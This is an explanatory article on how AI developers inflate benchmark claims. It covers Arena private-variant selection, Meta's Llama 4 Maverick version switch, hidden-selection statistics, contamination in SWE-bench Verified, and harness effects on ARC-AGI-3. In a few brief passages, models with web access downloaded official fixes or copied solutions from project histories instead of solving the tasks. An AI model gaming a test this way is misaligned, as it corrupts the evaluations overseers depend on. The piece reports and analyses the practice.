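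In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena also objected that the simulation did not separate luck from real differences between versions. Arena considers helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job. Its objection to treating the whole simulated gain as bias is fair. Arena added that the bias shrinks towards zero as fresh votes arrive. That is true in the long run, but a company quotes its rating at launch, before those votes come in.

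In response to the experiment with identical copies, Arena said that the two confidence intervals overlapped and that the gap was ordinary noise. The calculation above supports this explanation. The explanation is also compatible with the researchers' main complaint, because a developer who publishes the better of two results is exploiting ordinary noise.

Arena denied favouring big companies. It said that any developer can test as many variants as the site has capacity for, and that large labs submit more because they build more models. It said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including vision models, since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. It also denied that its policy was unstated, because it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that all developers may test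 multiple variants, which smaller developers may well not have realised from the earlier rules.

Another dispute was partly about definitions. Arena put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9% and accused the researchers of understating it as 8.8%. Singh and colleagues' paper attributes 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models that have published only their weights, the numbers needed to run them. The total is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. On the training experiment, Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so a gain there may not carry over to human voters. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but that describes how existing models compare and doesn't show what happens when a developer trains a model to do well on one of them.

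The Decoder reported that the site's operators had earlier said it was positive if private testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. Some experienced users doubted that those preferences were a good guide. Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, became suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far ahead of the rest but did worse in his own use. If voters reward the wrong qualities, collecting new votes won't help, because new voters will reward the same qualities.

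Arena first promised to mark a rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer that tested exactly ten would have avoided the label, although the best score among ten variants is already 17 points too high on average when each has 1,000 votes. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena marks the rating of any model it tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in, regardless of how many variants the developer tested. Arena doesn't specify how many votes are enough, or whether the old votes still count afterwards. It also hasn't adopted the proposal to publish every private result, so readers still don't know how many versions the developer chose from.

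### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a leaderboard score from a different version than the one it released. It put the model's weights online for anyone to download on 5 April 2025. Its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place, and said in the same sentence that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version". The label on LMArena also contained the word "Experimental". But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that Meta gave no warning that the freely available model might score differently, and that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

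Testers soon reported that Maverick did much worse elsewhere than its Arena rank suggested. Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers in them were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When Arena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth, so its style accounted for some of its success.

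Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena added the downloadable version to the site, and by 12 April it ranked 32nd. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* reported that it had placed behind older rivals, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rank makes the model look worse than it was because, as The Decoder cautioned, the gaps between models were often tiny. The released version ranked 15th of 101 models on an index when it came out, according to *Llama 4 Maverick* by the research group Epoch AI, so it was a respectable model, though it didn't deserve second place.

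Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained the models on test questions. He said users saw uneven quality because other companies' services needed a few days to get the new models running properly. Neither answer explains why Meta led with the score of a model that people couldn't download. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told an interviewer that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, treat this as an admission of manipulation.

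The ratings of Meta's other private variants remain unpublished, so it is unclear how the experimental version compared with them. In any case, luck in the voting is a poor explanation for the fall to 32nd, because the experimental and released versions were different models. Another 10,000 votes on the experimental version might have confirmed its high rating, but readers needed votes on the version that Meta had released.

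Under Arena's current policy, a developer can still get a rating by offering a model on Arena shortly before its wider release, but it must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. The public must get access within two weeks of the score. If the released model turns out to be different, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version.

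### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

Someone reading a leaderboard usually knows only the published scores. For that situation, Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many versions a developer could have tested in secret before its lead over a rival stops being good evidence that the developer has a better model.

They start by assuming that the developer tested k versions and that none is truly better than the rival. Luck is most likely to produce a large lead when every version is exactly as good as the rival, so they use that case. They put the scores on a scale where each has a standard error of 1. The correlation between the errors of any two versions is ρ_w, and the correlation between a version and the rival is ρ_b. The published lead, M, is the best version's score minus the rival's. It exceeds a value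 m with probability

Pr(M > m) = E_G[1 − Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ_w))^k],

where G is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b.

G is the luck that all k leads share. It includes the rival's luck, because every version is compared with the same rival score. Once G is fixed, the only noise left in each version is its own independent noise, of size √(1 − ρ_w), the same factor that shrank the excess earlier. The term with the power k is the probability that all k leads stay below m, so one minus that term is the probability that at least one lead exceeds m. E_G averages this probability over all values of G.

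A lead counts as evidence if luck would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. For a given lead, Yang and Chen find the largest k that still meets this standard, then repeat the calculation for different values of ρ_w to produce a sensitivity curve. For example, a point on the curve might show that a lead still counts as evidence with as many as 17 hidden versions if every pair of them has a correlation of at least 0.56. Every pair has to meet this condition because one unusual version among many near-copies gives the developer another real chance of a lucky score.

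Without hidden versions, a lead must be at least 1.645 times its standard error, a ratio called z. With 27 hidden versions and a ρ_b of 0.5, z must be at least 2.68 if the versions' correlation is at least 0.56, or 2.31 if it is at least 0.86. The Bonferroni correction, a standard method that needs no assumption about correlation, requires a z of at least 2.90.

It is hard to know which correlation to assume. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark with 1,319. The typical correlation between versions was about 0.90 across all the questions together, but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The average gives both benchmarks equal weight, so most of its noise comes from the smaller one, GSM8K, on which the versions agreed much less. By the √(1 − ρ) rule, choosing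 the best version gains more than twice as much at 0.46 as at 0.90. The correlation went back up to 0.92 when they allowed for chance in the choice of MMLU's subjects as well as its questions.

They then audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that one model was better than a closely ranked model from another developer. In 391 of these, the lead lacked statistical support even if developers had tested no hidden versions. The median z was only 0.17. Neighbours in a list of almost 400 models are bound to be close, so this doesn't mean the top models are no better than the bottom ones. But most claims of a one-place lead were too weak for hidden testing to matter.

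The correlation between hidden versions did matter for first place, where the lead had a z of 2.61. A correlation of 0.56 was enough for this lead to survive 17 hidden versions but not 20. To survive 27, it needed a correlation of at least 0.69. When Yang and Chen also allowed for uncertainty in their other estimates, the limit fell from 17 versions to eight. On a later edition of the leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's lead had a z of 3.01 and survived 27 hidden versions under all of these corrections.

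In a public set of 135,632 Arena battles, the estimated correlations for pairs of models from the same company were between −0.05 and −0.02. These are close to zero, partly because the models take part in separate battles. This suggests that developers who test private variants on Arena get nearly the full benefit of luck.

Yang and Chen's method can't show how many versions a developer tested, or whether it tested any in secret. They take the figure of 27 from Meta's tests on Arena and use it only as a reference point for the other leaderboard. They also can't measure the correlation among hidden versions, and the public models they studied may be a poor guide to a large company's private ones. A lead that fails the test may still be real, and passing is evidence that at least one of the developer's versions, not necessarily the published one, beats the rival.

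The method also assumes that the developer fixed its set of versions before seeing any scores. Its guarantee does not cover a developer who uses the results to tailor the next version. The method also would not have caught the switch of versions in the Maverick case, because it uses only scores. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask developers how many versions they tested and request a record of how they fixed the set beforehand. Alternatively, an operator can test the chosen version on new data, which removes the need to know how many others there were.

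## Choosing which tests and comparisons to show

A company that has settled on one final version of its model and tested it fairly still has to choose which scores to put in the launch table, which rival models to show beside them and how to draw the chart. Each of these choices can make the model look better than it is, even if every number is correct.

### Which tests appear

Take two imaginary models, Alder and Birch, from rival companies. Alder's developer has run both on the same six tests.

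| Test | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing software | 72% | 68% |
| Writing new software | 64% | 66% |
| Mathematics | 91% | 89% |
| Science questions | 84% | 87% |
| Office work | 55% | 61% |
| Web research | 78% | 70% |
| Average of all six | 74.0% | 73.5% |

The models have almost the same average score overall. But if Alder's developer publishes only the software repair, mathematics and web research results, Alder leads by an average of 80.3% to 75.7%. If Birch's developer publishes only the other three tests, Birch leads by an average of 71.3% to 67.7%. Both posts would be accurate, but their readers would reach opposite conclusions about which model is better.

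AI companies choose very different tests. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) lists every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in the announcement of only one model. The most common was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students, which appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the 15th in 16.0%. Two announcements may therefore have few tests in common.

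Part of this variety is innocent, because the study covered models that produce images, audio and video as well as text, and a speech test is no use for a coding model. The study also left out system cards, where developers may report results that they omit from the announcement. The figures show how hard launch posts are to compare, but they aren't evidence that any developer hid a bad result.

The tests also change quickly. Baack and colleagues found that 71.9% of the benchmarks in use in 2025 were no more than about three years old, and 28.1% dated from that year. During the year, announcements featured mathematics and coding tests less often and tests of agents more often. One year of data can't show how long a typical benchmark lasts, but companies sometimes keep using one after its flaws are known. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only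 chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's appearances in that year's announcements came after this report. However, the two subjects make up less than a fifth of the exam, so probably only about 5% of its questions have conflicting answers.

Developers increasingly write the tests themselves. In the 2025 announcements, developers tested their own models on 36 benchmarks they had wholly or partly created, and more than half of these were new that year. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic built a biology test called BioMysteryBench for Claude Fable 5. A developer can unintentionally bias its own test in its model's favor, because the tasks it considers important are probably the ones it has been training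 the model to do.

### Which rivals, and whose numbers

A developer can make its lead look larger by comparing its model with an old version of a rival model. Anthropic did this in the 2024 table described earlier, which compared Claude 3 Opus with a year-old GPT-4, though the company had a fair reason.

A developer can also leave out competitors' models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%, but gave no results for other companies' models. This is evidence that OpenAI's models improved, but it doesn't help a customer choose between OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders can't run the missing comparison because they don't have the test.

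A company that includes rivals in a comparison must choose whose measurements of them to use. Suppose Birch's developer reports that Birch scores 74% on software repair, while Alder's developer measured Birch at 68%. With the higher figure, Birch's average rises to 74.5% and Birch overtakes Alder. Both measurements may be correct, because the result depends on the prompt, the harness and the limits on time and computing. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes many such choices, which make any two scores hard to compare. Gaps of this size occur in practice. According to Cummins-Mburu and colleagues, Google reported 71.8% for a Gemini model on MMLU, the large multiple-choice exam, while outside researchers measured 65.2%.

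Alder's developer can either test Birch or copy its published score, and which is fairer depends on the case. If the developer tests both models, the conditions match, but its engineers know how to get the best out of Alder and may use Birch less skillfully. Birch's published score reflects its own developer's best efforts, but the test conditions probably differ.

Many developers copy rival models' scores from other reports. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports from 2020 to 2026 on open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers reran the rival models under one setup in eight of the reports, and took some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports in 22. Only eight reports included any evaluation by a third party. The team behind Mistral 7B, a small French model, did better by rerunning every comparison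 model with its own test software, and its report also mentions an independent human evaluation.

Language models did the coding for Türkoğlu's study, and no person has checked it. A program did confirm that every quotation the coders relied on was in the report, and the two main coders agreed well on these questions. The sample leaves out models without a linked paper, which are the least documented, and readers can infer little from it about closed products such as ChatGPT.

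Two scores on the same benchmark may not cover the same tasks. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks would score just under 72% on all 500 if it failed the other 23. The real effect is usually much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, and calculated that this would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.

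### Error bars and charts

If each test in the imaginary table has 500 tasks, five of the six leads could be due to chance. In software repair, for example, Alder leads by four points, but the 95% margin of error on the gap is nearly six. Only Alder's eight-point lead in web research exceeds its margin. Readers can't see this difference in a table without error bars. These margins treat the two models' errors as independent, so comparing the models task by task would usually give narrower ones.

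Results also vary from one run to the next. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues gave leading models the same set of about 100 everyday tests each day from 17 to 31 August 2026. The top three, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, often swapped places. A company that tested on a single day could truthfully report the order it found, and one that tested on several days could choose which day's order to report.

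A developer that trained the same model again from a different random start would also get somewhat different scores. Only four of the 40 reports in Türkoğlu's sample mention more than one training run or give the spread between runs, and none of the 26 from 2024 onwards does. Few companies would pay for a second full training run just to measure this variation, because it can cost as much as the first. Repeating a test on the finished model costs far less.

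The way a company draws a chart can make a tiny lead look large. On a bar chart that starts at zero, Alder's average of 74.0% and Birch's 73.5% look almost the same. If the axis starts at 73%, Alder's bar is twice as tall as Birch's. Reporting errors instead of correct answers has a similar effect. Alder scores 91% in mathematics and Birch scores 89%, so Alder's developer could write that it makes 18% fewer mistakes.

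A chart's axis can reasonably start above zero when all the leading models score between 90% and 95%, because starting at zero would make differences that may matter hard to see. A clearly labelled axis with error bars lets readers see the gap and judge whether it is larger than chance would produce.

### Contamination and tuning to the test

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains that benchmarks let developers do anything they like with the training data, then rank models on separate test data. Contamination breaks this arrangement because the model has already been trained on the test data.

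A developer can also tune a model to a test without showing it the test's tasks. The developer might train the model on thousands of similar problems, or keep whichever training methods raise the score. The model may gain real skills this way, but its score on that test will tend to rise faster than its ability at other work.

Evaluators can look for contamination by comparing results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two popular sets of programming exercises. Models did better on the exercises that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, since common exercises may also be easier.

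### The rise and withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, the 2023 benchmark that Cognition used for Devin, gives a model a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source projects, along with the project's code as it stood at the time. The model writes a patch (a change to the code) without seeing the tests that will grade it. The patch must pass both the tests that check that it solves the problem and the tests that check that it hasn't broken anything else.

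Some tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair. One required a patch to produce a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI therefore hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three people checked each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators then built SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the rest (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Because the model was the same, a chart that combined the two benchmarks would have wrongly shown a large improvement in its ability.

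OpenAI warned in the same post that models had probably seen the tasks in training, because the projects' code is public. Developers adopted the benchmark anyway, and Baack and colleagues ranked it seventh in popularity for 2025 overall and fourth among closed models. Between August 2025 and February 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI began to ask whether the remaining failures came from limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

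OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* on 23 February 2026. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the task description. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a patch that solved the problem but used a different name failed.

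The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that wrote good patches for every sound task but couldn't guess the hidden requirements in the others would score about 84%, only three points above the record at the time.

OpenAI also found signs of memorisation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning identified roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description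 and the corrected line of code.

This is strong evidence that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much memorisation raised their scores, and OpenAI gave no estimate. The benchmark's unfair tests also lower scores by rejecting good patches, while memorised details raise them by helping models pass. If some models memorised more than others, even the ranking may be wrong.

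OpenAI may have had a competitive motive for abandoning the benchmark, since models from its rival Anthropic had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history, according to *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. But OpenAI had helped to create the benchmark, found the first signs of memorisation in its own models, and published examples that others can check. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contained errors, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

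OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

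These figures imply that a model scoring 80.3% passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It may have guessed or memorized the hidden requirements, or the tests may have been too weak to catch an incomplete fix, another fault OpenAI found.

Companies sometimes disclose the problem in small print. Ganhotra found notes about memorisation beside the SWE-Bench Pro scores in the launches of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail covering known faults, hidden requirements and checks for leaks, plus a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would be especially useful because it would show readers how much the doubtful tasks affect the result.

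### From a score to a broad ability

A company can run a sound test, report it fairly and still claim too much from it. Stanford HAI's example is GPQA, a respected set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer such questions, but companies have also used it to support claims of "graduate-level reasoning", which need more evidence. The most popular version, GPQA Diamond, covers only chemistry (47%), physics (43%) and biology (10%), by Baack and colleagues' count. GPQA's creators wanted hard questions for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems whose answers they struggle to check, and didn't design it as a general measure of reasoning.

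To support the broader claim, a company could show that its model does equally well when the questions are reworded, when there are no options to choose from, and in subjects such as law or history. It would also have to rule out that the model was recalling memorized answers. Stanford HAI similarly argues that solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems doesn't by itself show that a model reasons like an expert mathematician, who also needs common sense and the ability to adapt. A model may well have these abilities, but the company would need other evidence to show it.

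Companies can use the same test to support quite different claims. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and others listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". A reader who sees good scores under both coding and reasoning may think a model has shown two abilities when both scores come from the same kind of problem.

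SWE-bench Verified scores can overstate how many real bug reports a model can handle. METR measured this gap by asking four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 patches by five AI models without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed human patches that their projects had accepted years before, and would now have accepted only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the benchmark's.

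Some patches were only untidy, while others failed to fix the bug or broke something else. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of better work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a rejected patch. METR also thought better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the measured gap may be out of date.

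### The developers' replies

Developers have good reasons to keep changing tests. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, says developers were leaving SWE-bench Verified because scores were close to the maximum. Models are also more likely to have seen a benchmark's tasks the longer those tasks have been online. Private tests written by a developer are less likely to leak into training data, but they are harder for outsiders to check. A company can also change tests because its model has started to lose, and readers can't easily tell this from an honest replacement. Reporting results on both the old and new tests for one more release would help.

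A table with 231 rows would also be too long for a launch post, and most customers care about only a few kinds of work. This justifies a short table in the post, but a company can still put the full results in the system card and explain how it chose the highlights.

The case against expecting developers to rerun tests on every rival model is stronger. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite one independent project where running nine models on nine benchmarks once cost $40,000, and an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models is growing threefold to 18-fold a year. Some rival models aren't available to run at all. Even with the money and the access, a developer's staff may not know a competitor's model well enough to test it properly. Copying a published score can then be the most reasonable choice. Marking the score as copied takes almost no effort, and Türkoğlu recommends that reports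 do so.

Independent groups can run some of these comparisons themselves. CAIS, for instance, runs all the models it compares on SWE-Bench Pro in the same setup. That removes the developers' control over the comparison, but the benchmark still contains broken tasks.

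## How the software around a model changes its score

Testing every model in the same setup makes a comparison fairer, but the setup still affects the scores and may suit one model better than another. The harness, which is the software around the model, can change a score substantially. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on the same set of games.

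### What a harness controls

By itself, a language model retains nothing from one request to the next. Each time the model has to act, the harness sends it a text containing all the information it will have about the task so far. If the model works out in its private reasoning that the blue key opens the red door, but the harness passes on only its last move, the model has to work that out again at the next step.

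A long job eventually produces more text than a model can take in at once. A simple harness either stops there or truncates the conversation by dropping the oldest messages, which can lose an early discovery completely. Others use compaction, in which the model summarises the work so far and continues from the summary. This usually keeps the main points but loses details.

The tools available to a model can also change its score. Mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source harness for coding, only lets a model type commands, while Anthropic's product Claude Code adds tools for reading, searching and editing files. Internet access can ruin a test by letting models look up the answer. Liu and Han (2026) first ran the coding tasks in *What Does a Harness Buy?* with web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut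 the connection.

The number of attempts also changes the score. OpenAI reported that Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Finally, most recent models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they think in writing before they answer. More effort usually raises both the score and the time per answer.

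### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. As the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action at a time, by pressing one of a few keys or selecting a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. It published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps another 55, the semi-private set, for testing commercial models.

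The score depends on how many actions the model needs. If a typical successful human tester completed a level in h actions and the model took a, then

level score = (h/a)²,

with h/a capped at 1.15. A model that takes 20 actions where people took ten gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A level that the model doesn't complete scores zero. Later levels count for more, no game can score above 100%, and the final score is the average over all games.

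A model could score about 63% by completing every level with 26% more actions than people, or by matching people on 63% of the games and completing no levels in the rest. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that a model finished 62.7% of the games.

### Astra in two harnesses

In the foundation's Standard harness, Astra receives the current picture of the game, thinks privately, and writes a reply that ends with an action. The harness plays the action and carries the reply, but not the private thinking, forward to the next turn. Astra therefore has to put anything it will need later into its reply. According to OpenAI's account of the harness in July, it also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

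The Provider Adapter harness uses the same games but adds two features of OpenAI's own system. It keeps Astra's private reasoning from turn to turn, in a form the foundation can't read, and it compacts long conversations instead of cutting off the beginning. If Astra works out on turn 12 that a lever moves a wall by two cells, it still has that reasoning on turn 13. In the Standard harness, it would have to work this out again unless it had made a note.

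ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs on the semi-private games at every effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
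| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, at about $19,000. The Provider Adapter run cost less because the model could keep its earlier conclusions instead of working them out again. On games Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting, it used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that companies charge for) in the Provider Adapter.

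Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. There was little or no private reasoning to keep, so much of that gain may have come from compaction. But the two harnesses differ both in compaction and in whether they keep private reasoning, so these results can't show how much each contributed. Oddly, Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning, possibly because without private reasoning it did its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness carried forward.

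The foundation runs each setting once, so differences of a point or two may be noise. The 99.9% score is the best of six Provider Adapter results, but all six were at least 96.7%, so picking the best one affects the score far less than the choice of harness does.

### Why 99.9% and 7.8% are not comparable

OpenAI's launch table compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter, while the other two came from the Standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run in OpenAI's own harness with two settings changed, but didn't mention that the other models had not. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch report had repeated the comparison without this caveat.

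In the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%. Astra's score is still eight times Sol's, and the runs cost about the same. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts the cost of Sol's run at $25,100. So the improvement was real and very large, but 37 of the 92 points between the two published scores came from changing Astra's harness.

The other fair comparison would test both models with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI had tested Sol with the same two features in July, but on the public games, where it scored 38.3%. That score can't be fairly compared with Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private games either, because the two sets differ in difficulty. It's unclear which set is harder, since the public games are easier according to the foundation's April paper but harder according to ARC Prize's current testing policy. If the two features had tripled Sol's semi-private score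 as they did its public one, Sol would have reached about 22%, still far behind Astra.

Astra's lead over Opus 5 is harder to judge. ARC Prize had only a short time to test Opus 5 and ran it on ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort, according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The team behind Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, later reported 99.95% with Opus 5 in its general-purpose harness. Outside developers normally have only the public games, so this result isn't directly comparable with Astra's official one, but it suggests that much of the 70-point gap in OpenAI's table came from the harness. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 all above 97%, so the test is now of little use for comparing the leading models.

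### The argument over the right harness

Five weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that a test that discards a model's private reasoning measures the model under conditions its users don't face. Sol's 7.8% score had puzzled the company because the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed and helped solve open problems in mathematics. Staff checked the records and found that Sol was studying each game from scratch on every turn. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning during a task, and ChatGPT and Codex also retain it.

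Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with reasoning retained and compaction on, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI had a competitive reason to publish this, because Opus 5 had taken the record from Sol five days earlier. But any developer who uses OpenAI's programming interface (API) can use the same settings, and ARC Prize later measured an even larger effect when it tested Astra.

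The foundation originally planned to use no special harness for official scores because it worried that engineers would build their own understanding of the games into the software. To test this, it had researchers design harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the others. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% with one of these harnesses. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The 97.1% therefore reflected human ingenuity that didn't carry over to new games. A single minimal interface keeps that ingenuity out of the scores and lets readers compare models from different companies. The foundation also thinks that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

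This is a strong argument against harnesses built for particular games, but retained reasoning and compaction contain no knowledge of any game. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a reply in which François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, accepted this distinction. He ruled out custom-made harnesses but allowed general settings that every API customer can use. The comparison may become less equal if each company uses its own settings, but Chollet considered this acceptable as long as reports state the settings and the cost clearly.

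The foundation now publishes both scores with labels. Ranking models requires scores from the same harness, so the 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other models when all of them have the same minimal interface and must keep their own notes. The 99.9% better shows how well Astra can do with the memory features that OpenAI designed for it, and it is more relevant to a business that builds on OpenAI's API and turns those features on. If the business's own software discards the model's reasoning, its results may be closer to the 62.7%.

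Neither score shows that Astra is AGI. Before any model came close to a perfect score, ARC Prize warned that achieving one would not prove that a model is AGI, and it repeated this when Astra came out. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most work.

### How much harnesses matter on other tests

Several studies elsewhere have found that changing the harness can greatly change a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro's coding tasks in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites a leaderboard on which a single model's score varied by up to nearly 48 points between harnesses.

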